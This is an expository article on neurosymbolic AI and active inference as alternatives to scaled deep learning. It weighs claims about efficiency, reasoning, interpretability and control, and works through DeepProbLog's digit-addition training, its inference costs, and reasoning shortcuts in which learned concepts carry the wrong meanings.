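# Neurosymbolic AI and active inference as alternatives to scaled deep learning: claims, evidence and safety

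## What is claimed for neurosymbolic AI and active inference

Advocates of neurosymbolic AI and active inference offer them as alternatives, or necessary additions, to training ever larger neural networks on ever more data, the method behind today's strongest AI systems. A neurosymbolic system combines a learned neural network with an explicit symbolic component, such as a set of rules, a planner or a proof checker. An active-inference agent has a probabilistic model of its surroundings and picks actions that suit its preferences and reduce its uncertainty. Advocates say these systems need less data and energy, reason more reliably, and are easier to understand and control. Meanwhile, large networks have kept improving, and some of the best recent results come from very large networks with symbolic tools attached. Whether either approach is an alternative to scale therefore has to be judged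 case by case.

### Networks, scaling and symbols

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. The lecture notes *Deep Learning for Physicists* (Hanada, 2026) start with the task of telling cats from dogs. A colour picture of 100 by 100 pixels amounts to 30,000 numbers, three per pixel, which the network has to turn into a 0 for a dog or a 1 for a cat. Engineers supply labelled pictures instead of describing what a cat looks like. They also define a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's answers are, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers it. The engineers then test the network on pictures they held back, because a network that had only memorised its examples would get those right and fail on new ones. What the network has learned is stored in its parameters, and no individual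 parameter has a stated meaning.

A large language model is a network of this kind that is first trained to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. Developers call this stage pretraining. In a second stage, reinforcement learning, the model produces answers and developers adjust its parameters to make answers that earn a high reward more likely.

Scaling means enlarging the network, its training data and the computing power behind it. It became a strategy because the returns are predictable. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues showed that the loss of language models falls along a smooth curve. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes it as a power law, which one can write as

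L(C) = L∞ + A · C^(−α)

Here C stands for model size, data or computing power, L∞ is a floor that scaling cannot push the loss below, A is a constant, and α sets how quickly the loss approaches the floor. For language models α is small. If it were 0.07, doubling C would remove about 5% of the loss above the floor, and halving that part would take roughly a 20,000-fold increase in C. Developers accept the high cost partly because they can forecast a large run before paying for it. As *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) explains, they fit the curve to many small, cheap runs and extrapolate. However, the curve is only an empirical fit, and its slope differs between experimental regimes.

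A symbolic system starts from the other end. People write facts and rules in a language with exact meanings, and a program works out what follows. d'Avila Garcez (2025), in *Neurosymbolic AI*, uses the relation "greater than" as an example:

For any X, Y and Z: if X > Y and Y > Z, then X > Z.

If the program is told that tower A is taller than tower B and that B is taller than C, it concludes that A is taller than C, without anyone having compared the two. The same rule works for a thousand towers, or for numbers, and a reader can follow every step. But the rule can't find the towers in a photograph. That requires connecting the symbol "tower A" to a patch of pixels, which researchers call grounding, and a neural network is the obvious candidate for doing it.

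### Where the two traditions come from

The symbolic and neural styles of AI were closely related at first. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described networks of idealised nerve cells in "A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity". According to d'Avila Garcez, the two styles split after the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, the founding meeting of AI as a field.

Symbolic AI was more successful at first. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon proposed in 1976 that a system for manipulating symbols has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligence, and in the 1980s expert systems, programs that applied hand-written rules to a specialist's problems, succeeded commercially. In *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026) attribute symbolic AI's failure to reach human-level AI partly to a lack of grounding, meaning that its symbols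 were disconnected from the world, and add that its systems struggled in messy, open-ended settings. Connectionists instead built networks of simple units that learn from examples. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn objected in 1988 that nothing in those networks guaranteed compositionality, the property by which anyone who understands "Mary loves John" also understands "John loves Mary". Paul Smolensky replied that year, in effect, that symbolic structure could be related to finer-grained activity in a network, which encouraged attempts to combine the two approaches.

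Early builders of hybrid systems translated logical rules into the starting weights of a network, trained it on data, then tried to extract a revised set of rules. d'Avila Garcez still defines the field by this loop, which he calls the neurosymbolic cycle. *Neuro-symbolic approaches in artificial intelligence* (Hitzler, Eberhart and colleagues, 2022) describes the subject as niche until deep learning took off. Deep learning's success revived interest in hybrids, and so did its critics, above all the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. He argued in 2018 that deep learning had no natural way to handle hierarchy, causal reasoning or algebra-like variables.

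Active inference comes from neuroscience. In the mid-2000s Karl Friston of University College London proposed the free-energy principle as an account of the brain. On this view, an organism that stays intact behaves as though it had a model of what causes its sensations, and it keeps those sensations from becoming too surprising by revising its beliefs or acting on the world. *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles* (Friston, Ramstead and colleagues, 2022) turned the idea into an engineering programme. All twenty authors list an affiliation with VERSES, a Los Angeles company that develops AI along these lines, so the paper also promotes the company's plans. It equates the programme's second stage, "sophisticated intelligence", with what is popularly called artificial general intelligence, and gives a timeframe of one year for it. That year has passed, whether counted from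 the first version or the January 2024 revision, and the strongest general-purpose systems are still large language models.

### Ways of joining a network to symbols

There are four main ways of making the join, and they differ in where any guarantee ends up.

Developers can use rules in training by adding a penalty to the loss whenever the network's output breaks a rule. Physics-informed networks are trained this way, with equations as the rules. The penalty makes violations rarer but doesn't rule them out. In another design, a network converts input such as an image into symbols with probabilities attached, and a logic program draws conclusions from them. A network can also call a tool. When a user asks ChatGPT how far Chicago is from Tokyo, the model can send the question to Wolfram Alpha, a symbolic knowledge engine, and report the result. The quality of the answer then depends on whether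 the model picks the right tool and phrases the request well. A separate program can also check the network's output. In Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, a network proposes steps of a mathematical proof and Lean, a proof checker, accepts only valid ones, so a finished proof is sound regardless of how the network found it.

Researchers disagree over how much of this should be called neurosymbolic. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, 2026) applies the term broadly, placing systems as different as AlphaGo and tool-using language models on four scales: reasoning, assurances, interfacing and learning. d'Avila Garcez is one of its seventeen authors, so the two texts are not independent.

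### The four claims

The boldest numerical claims concern data and energy. *Neurosymbolic AI as an antithesis to scaling laws* (Velasquez, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025) compares the human brain with GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. A brain running at 20 watts uses about 3.15 megawatt-hours in 18 years, while training GPT-3 took 1,287 megawatt-hours, about 400 times as much. The comparison is loose, because one training run serves every copy of a model, whereas each person has to grow up separately. Engineers also can't learn from the brain's low energy use which symbols to add to a network. The paper's engineering examples are stronger evidence. In one, a system for predicting the motion of an off-road vehicle combined neural networks with equations for physical conservation laws. It matched the best existing method with 1% of the training data, 0.1% of the training time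 and 96.9% fewer parameters.

Explicit rules are meant to reduce the number of examples a system needs. A learner driver who has been told to stop at red lights does not have to crash to learn the rule, and a few such rules combine to cover many situations. d'Avila Garcez adds that a system that has learned "greater than" from towers of blocks should need fewer examples to learn it for handwritten digits. Friston and colleagues argue from theory that an agent that minimises free energy looks for the simplest model that still predicts well. It should therefore get by on "smart data" rather than "big data", and they say it could do so without the usual high-performance processors. They support the claim about energy use with a physical lower bound on the energy needed to update beliefs, not with measurements from a working machine. They also concede that exact probabilistic inference is computationally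 very demanding and that practical systems have to approximate it.

*The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* (Belle and Marcus, 2026) gives the fullest statement of the claim about reliable reasoning. Belle and Marcus point out that a network computes a probability distribution over possible outputs, and some of that probability can fall on outputs that violate a constraint, which is serious if the constraint concerns safety. d'Avila Garcez stresses that errors accumulate across steps. To name the mother of the singer of "Superstition", a system must first identify Stevie Wonder and then his mother, and an error at either step makes the answer wrong. If each step is independent and 99% reliable, a chain of 100 steps comes out right only about 37% of the time, whereas a chain of logical rules does not become less reliable as it gets longer.

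Symbolic reasoning has to start from true premises and correct rules, and its proponents are fairly open about the difficulty of ensuring this. d'Avila Garcez calls extracting rules from networks the main bottleneck of his method and doubts that it is possible for large language models. Belle and Marcus acknowledge that a network can learn something other than what its rules were meant to teach it, and they call the neurosymbolic approach probably necessary for progress but not sufficient.

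The two traditions' claims are most alike on interpretability. Belle and Marcus count opacity among the basic limitations of neural networks, and Chiatti and colleagues want shared representations through which people can both instruct a system and get explanations from it. For active inference, Friston and colleagues promise models with explicit beliefs about distinct hidden states of the world, which an auditor could query directly and examine afterwards. How interpretable a system is depends on which part of it one wants to understand. Chiatti and colleagues note that AlphaProof's proofs can be inspected, but the reasons it tries a particular lemma are hidden in the network.

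The last claim is controllability, the ability to limit or redirect a system. d'Avila Garcez imagines extracting a rule "A implies B" from a medical network, finding the smallest change to A that would bring the probability of B below one half, and feeding the corrected knowledge back into training. Chiatti and colleagues point to layers that assign zero probability to any output that breaks a stated requirement. Active inference offers a more indirect form of control. Designers write an agent's preferences into its model as a probability distribution over what it expects to observe, so what the agent seeks is at least stated explicitly. Friston and colleagues do not present this as a solution to AI safety, and they say that bias and abuse of power will call for regulation and social policy whatever the architecture.

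### The case for scale

The best-known argument against building human knowledge into AI comes from *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), which reviewed seventy years of research. Sutton concluded that built-in knowledge repeatedly helped early on, but progress then levelled off, and the breakthrough came from methods that could use more computation. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of the game. Go followed the same course twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods overtook systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract, and in computer vision, neural networks displaced hand-designed features.

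That history is stronger evidence against hand-made knowledge than against symbols themselves. Sutton says that learning and search both keep improving with more computation, and a chess program searches over explicit positions under explicit rules. Velasquez and colleagues offer AlphaStar, a system that plays the video game StarCraft II, as a counterexample. It first learned from 987,000 replays of games by strong human players, and it did much worse when its developers left out the human strategies. Velasquez and colleagues grant that more training might have closed the gap. Despite their paper's title, they conclude that symbols and scale are complementary.

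Recent evidence gives scaling a good deal of support. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist released the company's figures for pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for the evaluation group METR, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast. Raschka (2026) took the data as confirmation of the claim in his title, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. Kaplan (2026) also published a falling loss curve for Anthropic's models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. These curves plot loss against time rather than computing power, so they cannot separate the effect of bigger training runs from that of better methods.

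Training after pretraining also improves capability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that they scored 127 and 149 on a general capability index and credits much of the difference to reinforcement learning. METR also tracks "time horizons", the length of tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take skilled humans. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the time horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The figure in March 2025 was about one hour.

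Against this background, d'Avila Garcez's December 2025 verdict that the "scale is all you need" approach "has failed" looks premature at best, and the studies of weak reasoning that Belle and Marcus cite date from 2022 to 2025. The critics are still partly right. METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The gains from reinforcement learning are clearest in mathematics and coding, where software can check an answer automatically, so scaled models have themselves benefited from symbolic checking. Deng and Li (2025), in *How large language models need symbolism*, take what seems a sensible middle position: scaling works where data are abundant, symbols matter most where data are scarce, and neither point means that scaling has reached its limit.

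### What a fair test needs

The proponents' own examples show how easily a comparison can favor one system. Both systems should get the same inputs. If a planner receives the exact position of every object and the neural network receives camera images, the result mostly measures how hard it is to locate objects from images. Both should also have the same prior knowledge, or the test should count the effort of supplying it. The off-road system needed little data partly because people had already worked out the relevant physics. That is a good reason to use it, but it doesn't show that the system learns faster.

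The rival must also be strong and current, and someone other than the claimant should choose the tasks. Ctrl-G, another of Velasquez and colleagues' examples, meets neither condition. It combines a 7-billion-parameter language model with a 2-billion-parameter probabilistic model that enforces logical constraints. Human judges preferred it to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 by more than 30%, but the task was to write text that obeyed logical constraints, which is what the added model is for, and both rivals are now several generations old.

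Each claim needs its own measurements. Tests of efficiency should count the measured energy used in training and in operation, the pretraining of any borrowed network, and the hours people spent writing rules. Parameter counts alone are not enough. A test of reliable reasoning should score the whole path from raw input to final answer, since even a flawless solver gives wrong answers to a badly translated question. A test of interpretability should ask people to use the explanation to predict what the system will do next or to find a fault planted in it. A readable rule is not evidence of interpretability until its fidelity to the system's behaviour is known. Chiatti and colleagues admit that their own scales are only qualitative and still lack metrics. To test controllability, an experimenter has to change a rule or a preference, then measure whether behaviour changes as intended in situations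 the designers did not foresee and how much the change impairs the system's ordinary work.

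## DeepProbLog: a network trained through logical rules, and what its symbols come to mean

DeepProbLog is a programming language in which a neural network supplies uncertain facts and logical rules draw conclusions from them. Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (*DeepProbLog*, 2018) built it as a small extension of ProbLog, an older language for reasoning with probabilities. To train the network, developers supply only the right final answer, and the rules determine how the network's outputs should change. The symbols between the network and the answer have readable names, which is why advocates call such systems interpretable. Researchers have since measured whether those names fit what the network has learned.

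### From two images to a sum

The standard task uses MNIST, a public collection of images of handwritten digits. Each training example consists of two images and the sum of their digits, so an image of a 3 and an image of a 5 come with the label 8. Nobody tells the system which digit either image shows. An ordinary network would learn to sort pairs of images directly into the 19 possible sums, from 0 to 18. The DeepProbLog program has two lines instead. One declares a network that takes a single image and gives a probability to each of the ten digits. The other is a rule:

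Images X and Y add up to Z if X shows the digit M, Y shows the digit N, and Z = M + N.

DeepProbLog builds on ProbLog, an existing method for reasoning with uncertain facts, which Manhaeve and colleagues illustrate with a burglar alarm. There is a 10% chance of a burglary and a 20% chance of an earthquake, and either one sets off the alarm. Mary hears the alarm half the time, and calls if she does. ProbLog multiplies the probabilities within each combination of true and false facts, then adds up the results for the combinations in which Mary calls, which gives 14%. DeepProbLog differs only in that some of the probabilities come from a neural network.

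If the label is 3, DeepProbLog first works backwards from the rule to find the digit pairs that add up to 3. It then runs the network on both images and uses the outputs as the probabilities of facts such as "the first image shows a 1". Next it rewrites these pairs as a logical formula and compiles it into a circuit of additions and multiplications. Evaluating the circuit gives the probability that the sum is 3.

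Here are some invented outputs from a network that is partway through training:

| Digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 to 9 together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First image (really a 1) | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Second image (really a 2) | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

Four pairs fit the label: 0 and 3, 1 and 2, 2 and 1, 3 and 0. Their probabilities add up to

P = (0.05 × 0.10) + (0.60 × 0.70) + (0.20 × 0.10) + (0.05 × 0.05) = 0.4475

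The correct sum is 3, so training should push P towards 1. The loss is −ln P, here about 0.80, and it falls as P rises. Training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to each output of the network. The probability that the first image is a 1 appears once in the formula for P, multiplied by 0.70, so the gradient of P with respect to it is 0.70. The gradient of the loss is therefore −0.70 / 0.4475, or about −1.56. The probability that the first image is a 2 is multiplied by only 0.10, so the gradient of the loss with respect to it is about −0.22.

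Both gradients are negative, but the ten probabilities must add up to 1, so they cannot all rise. The network computes them from ten raw scores, and the gradient for a digit's score is the digit's current probability minus its share of P. For the digit 1 this is 0.60 − 0.42 / 0.4475, or about −0.34. For the digit 2 it is 0.20 − 0.02 / 0.4475, or about +0.16. Training moves each score against its gradient, so the score for 1 goes up and the score for 2 goes down. Through the rule, the network's fairly confident classification of the second image has helped to correct its classification of the first.

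From there the usual method for training networks takes over. For any parameter θ of the network, the chain rule of calculus gives

dL/dθ = ∂L/∂P × Σᵢ (∂P/∂pᵢ × ∂pᵢ/∂θ)

where L is the loss and the pᵢ are the network's outputs. The circuit supplies the terms ∂P/∂pᵢ, which it computes alongside P itself, and the network supplies ∂pᵢ/∂θ. The two parts meet only at the outputs, so a developer can replace the network without touching the rule.

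At the start of training, the network assigns every digit a probability of about 0.10, and a label of 3 shows only that both digits lie between 0 and 3. Labels of 0 and 18 are more informative, because a sum of 0 has to be two zeros and a sum of 18 has to be two nines. Once the network can recognise a zero, it can learn what a 1 looks like from pairs that sum to 1, and so on for the higher digits.

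### What knowing the rule was worth

In the extended version of the paper, Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog*, compared the system with an ordinary network that had to learn the 19 sums directly. These were the average accuracies on test pairs:

| Training pairs | Ordinary network | DeepProbLog |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 93.5% | 97.2% |
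| 3,000 | 78.3% | 92.2% |
| 300 | 23.6% | 67.2% |

The advantage grows as data become scarcer, although DeepProbLog's results with 300 pairs varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. The researchers then put the network trained on single digits into a program for adding two-digit numbers. Without further training, it got 93.4% of the sums right. An ordinary network got 60.9% right after training on 15,000 two-digit examples, and about 1% after training on 1,500. When the researchers replaced 80% of the single-digit labels with random numbers, a DeepProbLog program with an extra rule for noisy labels scored 73.2%, compared with 8.8% for the ordinary network.

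These results are old, and both systems used a network that was small even for the time. They are not a fair test of learning speed, because only DeepProbLog had the definition of addition, but they show how much data an exact rule can replace when somebody knows the rule. The transfer to two-digit numbers is more impressive, since the symbols "0" to "9" kept their meaning in a program the network had never been trained with.

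Recent work has concentrated on two difficulties that the digit task largely hides. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) identifies them as the amount of computation symbolic inference requires and the need for each symbol to mean the same thing in the network as in the rules. The paper came out of an October 2026 workshop held by the CNRS, France's national research organisation.

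### Why exact inference becomes expensive

In principle, DeepProbLog has to add up the probabilities of all the combinations that fit the answer. Computer scientists call this weighted model counting, where a "model" is an assignment of true and false to the facts that makes a formula true. Two digits allow 100 combinations, which a computer can list in an instant, but two five-digit numbers allow ten billion. A set of 21 yes-or-no facts about a street scene, such as "there is a red light", allows about two million.

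Weighted model counting is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions are each easy to check, such as seating guests so that no two enemies share a table. Even deciding whether any solution exists can be very hard, and no known algorithm counts them quickly in every case.

Compiling the formula into a circuit often avoids the full list. A circuit for adding long numbers, for example, can work column by column and pass on only the carry. Evaluating a circuit takes time proportional to its size, and the system can reuse it for questions of the same kind. The 2019 experiments used 19 circuits for the whole single-digit task, one for each possible sum. Preparing a query took 0.01 seconds on average, and evaluating it took 0.002 seconds. For a simplified poker game, the largest program in the study, preparation took 1.3 seconds and evaluation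 took 0.05 seconds. But no compiler can guarantee a small circuit. Marra and colleagues point out that in the worst case the circuit's size grows exponentially with the size of the formula, and it may then be impossible to build or store.

Researchers have several ways around this, though most have drawbacks. KLay, from 2025, rearranges circuits so that graphics processors can evaluate many parts at once. The answers stay exact, but someone still has to build the circuit. DPNL, from 2026, searches for the relevant combinations as it needs them instead of listing them all. Its approximate version can stop early and return guaranteed upper and lower limits for the probability, which is less precise than an exact answer. EXAL trains on a sample of the explanations that fit a label. A-NeSI trains a second network to predict the result of the inference, so repeated queries take little compute,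 but developers have to check the accuracy of its predictions on their own kind of data.

The largest example that Marra and colleagues describe is in protein design, where training handled samples with several thousand interacting amino acids by replacing one calculation over the whole protein with many local ones. The local calculations only approximate the full one, but an exact solver still enforces the constraints when the system makes a prediction. Marra and colleagues rightly use such cases to reject the blanket claim that neurosymbolic systems cannot scale. However, the examples show scaling with approximations suited to a particular problem, which is weaker than being able to enlarge a general-purpose network and forecast the gain.

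Other designs avoid some of this computation by treating the rules differently. In their overview *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025, revised August 2026), Marconato, Morettin and colleagues compare two of them with DeepProbLog. Logic Tensor Networks replace true and false with degrees of truth between 0 and 1. This removes the long sum, but two logically equivalent versions of a rule can then train the network differently. The Semantic Loss uses the sum during training to penalize the network for breaking the rules, then drops the rules afterwards, so the finished network is fast but can break them.

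### Right answers from wrong symbols

Researchers usually call the symbols that a network predicts "concepts" and the final answer the "label". In the digit task, the concepts are the two digits and the label is their sum. A reasoning shortcut occurs when the network gets the labels right and satisfies the rules, but its concepts stand for the wrong things.

The simplest example replaces addition with exclusive or (XOR). Each image now shows a 0 or a 1, and the label is 1 if the two bits differ and 0 if they are the same. Suppose that the network has learned to call every 0 a 1 and every 1 a 0:

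| True bits | Correct label | Bits the network reports | Label from the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

Every label is right even though every bit is wrong. The table covers all the possible cases, so more training data would not correct the swap, and testing the labels on new images would not reveal it. With addition the same swap fails at once, because 0 + 0 would become 1 + 1, which changes the sum from 0 to 2.

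One can put the condition in symbols. Let g be the true concepts in an input, α(g) the concepts that the network reports, and β the rule that turns concepts into a label. The network has learned a shortcut if

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data, although α(g) ≠ g for some of them.

This is easier to satisfy when the rule is loose or the training set has few combinations. Suppose an addition task has only two training pairs, a 4 and a 5 with the sum 9, and a 3 and a 2 with the sum 5. A network that reads 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4 gets both sums right. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces such errors to symmetries in the constraints, which are ways of exchanging symbols that leave the constraints satisfied.

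*Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) distinguishes shortcuts that satisfy the rules trivially from those in which the symbols take on a different but consistent meaning. Both kinds had appeared in DeepProbLog's 2019 experiments. In one, Manhaeve and colleagues gave the system three images and specified only that the first two digits add up to the third. The network soon classified every image as 0, since 0 + 0 = 0. To prevent this, they had to add a loss term that rewarded varied outputs, and only the strongest of the three settings they tried worked consistently.

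In the other, each picture showed two coins and was labelled according to whether they had landed the same way up. Out of 100 training runs, 56 found no solution, 11 found the intended one and 33 found another that was logically just as good, such as one with heads and tails swapped. Labelling one coin as heads or tails in ten of the pictures raised the number of runs that found the intended solution to 92.

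Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, give an example in which the mistake could kill someone. A self-driving car has the rule "if there is a pedestrian or a red light, stop". Its developers train its network on road pictures labelled only "stop" or "go". The network may learn to classify pedestrians as red lights. The car still stops for both, so it scores perfectly. The developers then put the same network into an ambulance and add a rule that the ambulance may pass red lights in an emergency. If a pedestrian steps into the road during an emergency, the network classifies the pedestrian as a red light, and the rules allow the ambulance to go.

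The logic correctly applied a correct rule to a false fact. As Marconato and colleagues note in their overview, the shortcut is harmless in the original car if only the right decision about stopping matters. It becomes harmful when developers reuse the concepts elsewhere or when someone relies on the system's explanation. If the car stopped for a pedestrian, its explanation would cite a red light that isn't there. A formal proof that the car always stops for "pedestrians" would be about the wrong objects. A shield, a layer of rules that blocks unsafe actions, would have the same weakness if it relied on these concepts.

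### How far apart the two accuracies are

Measuring the problem requires directly comparing the concepts a network predicts with the true ones. Marconato and colleagues did this in their 2023 experiments on DeepProbLog, the Semantic Loss and Logic Tensor Networks.

They first showed that a lack of data was not the only cause. For digit addition and an XOR task with three bits, they supplied every possible combination of concepts and, for each system, collected 30 trained networks that fitted the labels almost perfectly. Between 83% and 100% of the networks that processed the whole input at once had learned a shortcut, compared with none of those that processed each digit or bit separately. A network that processes both digits together can report them in the wrong order without changing the sum, and separate processing makes that impossible.

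The result for XOR depends on the number of bits, however. With two bits, as in the table above, a network that treats all the bits alike can swap 0 and 1 and still produce the right labels, but with three bits it can't, because swapping 0 and 1 throughout changes the label.

The next task used separate processing, but its training set contained only 16 of the 100 possible digit pairs, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. Many sums can come from either kind of pair (12 is both 4 + 8 and 5 + 7), so the system could swap the meanings of even and odd digits. The last task, BDD-OIA, used frames from real driving. The system had to predict four possible actions, such as stopping or turning left, using 21 intermediate yes-or-no concepts.

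Marconato and colleagues scored both levels with F1, a measure that penalises false alarms as well as missed cases and reaches 100 for a perfect result. The averages over ten runs were:

| Task and system | F1 for labels | F1 for concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Even and odd digits, DeepProbLog | 85.1 | 0.1 |
| Even and odd digits, Semantic Loss | 99.3 | 0.2 |
| Even and odd digits, Logic Tensor Networks | 98.1 | 0.3 |
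| Driving, DeepProbLog | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| Driving, DeepProbLog with concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| Driving, concept bottleneck model | 70.8 | 62.1 |

Guessing at random among ten digits would score around 10. A concept score near zero alongside nearly perfect sums therefore means that the network can tell the digits apart but consistently gives them the wrong names. The researchers designed the training set to allow this, so the figures are weak evidence of how often it happens by accident.

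The driving figures are better evidence about ordinary use, but training on actions alone explains only part of the low concept score. DeepProbLog scored 39.4 on concepts when trained on actions alone, and 60.5 when it also had labels for the concepts. The rest of the shortfall has other causes, one of which is poor annotation. In many frames where turning left was allowed, the annotators had marked the concepts needed to infer this as absent.

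The last row of the table counts against the claim that logical rules improve understanding. It shows a concept bottleneck model, a network that first predicts concepts chosen by people, using labels for them in training, and then computes its answer from those concepts. It needs no hand-written rules, yet it scored slightly higher than DeepProbLog with concept labels on both actions and concepts. This suggests that the labels made the concept names more accurate and that the rules contributed little to that. However, this version of the model also used some unnamed concepts, which makes its answers harder to trace, and unlike DeepProbLog, it could not guarantee that its predictions obeyed the traffic rules.

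Marconato and colleagues note in the overview that full digit addition, with all 100 pairs in the data and each image processed separately, has no shortcuts. DeepProbLog's early successes therefore did rest on symbols that stood for the digits they were named after, but they also came from an unusually favourable test.

### What it costs to fix the meanings

One remedy is to label some of the concepts, for example by marking certain images as "4" or "pedestrian". This works well when the labels cover enough cases. In the worst case, a flexible network can fit every labelled combination of concepts and still be wrong on the others, so a guarantee may require labelling every combination, which means over two million for the 21 driving concepts. A few labels can make no difference. On the even-odd task, DeepProbLog's concept score was still 0.1 with the concept labels that Marconato and colleagues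 supplied in 2023. Adding a training term that rewarded varied outputs raised the score to 88.0, and adding another that required the network to reconstruct the images raised it to 96.2.

How the system uses its labels matters as much as how many it has. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) describes a prototype method in which the network turns each image into a point in an internal space, where the labelled examples of each concept mark a centre. The network then gives each new image the concept whose centre is nearest. With one labelled example per concept, DeepProbLog's concept score rose from 4% to 96% on the even-odd task and from 25% to 94% on Kand-Logic, a set of visual logic puzzles. This is the most encouraging recent result, but the method relies on images of the same concept lying close together in the internal space, which is a fair assumption for handwritten digits but doubtful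 for busy streets. The paper also reports better concepts on the driving task, though in the overview's comparison neither prototypes nor ordinary concept labels removed every shortcut there.

Developers could instead ask a large pretrained model to label the concepts. The smaller system would then depend on the large model's knowledge of what pedestrians look like, much of which comes from scaled training. In their overview, Marconato and colleagues cite tests from 2025 in which such models got some basic visual concepts wrong. Models have improved since, so those tests are a poor guide to today's error rate, but any labeling mistakes would carry over into the symbols.

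Training the network on a second task can narrow what its symbols can mean, without any concept labels. In one of the 2023 experiments, DeepProbLog was given a few digit pairs and trained to predict their sum, their product or both. Its concept score was 0.0 with sums alone, 37.6 with products alone, even though it predicted the products perfectly, and 99.8 with both.

Even with both sums and products, the choice of examples matters. In the earlier toy set, with the pairs 4, 5 and 3, 2, a network that reads every 4 as 5 and every 5 as 4 still gets the correct sum, 9, and product, 20, for the first pair. The overview is therefore wrong to say that only the intended reading remains. Adding a pair such as 5 and 3 would rule out this swap. Outside arithmetic, the main difficulty is finding a second task that uses the same concepts in a different way and collecting labels for it.

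Adding a constraint takes less work when a suitable one exists. In the driving example, developers could add the rule that a traffic light is never red and green at once. A picture of a pedestrian crossing in front of a green light then exposes the shortcut, because reporting a red light as well as a green one would break the rule. This works only if someone thinks of the rule and the training data includes such pictures. Digit addition has no suitable constraint to add, because any further restriction on the digits would change what addition means.

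Developers can also check for shortcuts before training. The countrss tool estimates how many shortcuts a given set of rules and data allows, and a newer procedure from 2026 checks whether the constraints leave exactly one meaning for the symbols. Both require a description of which concept combinations occur in the data. After training, the surest check is to compare the learned concepts with true labels, but most applications lack those labels.

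### Systems that flag doubtful symbols

When no practical remedy removes a shortcut, it still helps to know which symbols to distrust. The bears method trains several networks on the same task and encourages them to find different solutions. One network might mistake pedestrians for red lights and another might mistake red lights for pedestrians, while all of them agree about green lights. Averaging their outputs then gives high confidence for green lights and low confidence for the other two concepts, and the predicted labels remain as accurate as before. According to the overview by Marconato and colleagues, five to ten networks are enough, though this still multiplies the computation needed for training. NeSyDM, a later method, trains a single, more elaborate network and matches its confidence to its accuracy as well as bears does, or better. Neither method corrects the concepts, but both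 show where a few human labels would help most.

An ordinary DeepProbLog program can't easily represent this kind of uncertainty. Suppose the input in the XOR task is a 1 followed by a 0, with the label 1. The labels cannot distinguish the reading "1, 0" from "0, 1", so a well-calibrated network would give each a probability of 50%. But if it predicts the two bits independently, the best it can do is give each bit a 50% chance of being 1. That puts 25% on each of the four combinations, including "0, 0" and "1, 1", so half of the probability falls on the wrong label. Training on labels therefore pushes the network towards unfounded certainty. Van Krieken and colleagues proved in 2025 that the same conflict arises for most rules. An ensemble avoids it because one network can assign nearly all its probability to "1, 0" and another to "0, 1".

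Marra and colleagues argue that treating symbolic concepts as independent is a modelling choice, and that the belief that they must be independent is a common misconception in the field. DeepProbLog starts from independent random choices, but its rules can make concepts depend on one another through a common cause. Other neurosymbolic systems represent the dependence directly. The proof about shortcuts applies only where a designer has chosen independent predictions.

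This is correct about what the languages can express. In practice, however, many fast inference methods rely on independence, so a designer who gives it up may face a harder form of the counting problem. Allowing dependence lets the system represent that the data support two readings, but it does not give the symbols the right meaning.

People can also correct the concepts while the system is running. A user who sees "red light" reported for a picture without one can change it and let the rules draw a new conclusion, and developers can use the correction for further training. This is an advantage over a network whose internal values have no names. But each check takes time and attention, and a partial correction can make matters worse. If the car has represented a pedestrian as a red light and the user deletes the red light without adding the pedestrian, the rules no longer give any reason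 to stop. Checking only the car's final decisions would not expose the fault, because those decisions were right.

### What a readable chain of rules explains

A DeepProbLog program can list the facts and rules that led to an answer, and the list is accurate. If it shows "red light, therefore stop", the system did compute "stop" from the symbol "red light". With a large language model, one usually can't be sure that a stated reason played any part in producing the answer. Marra and colleagues describe DeepProbLog's explanations as faithful to the symbolic computation, but add that these explanations do not show how the network produced its symbols.

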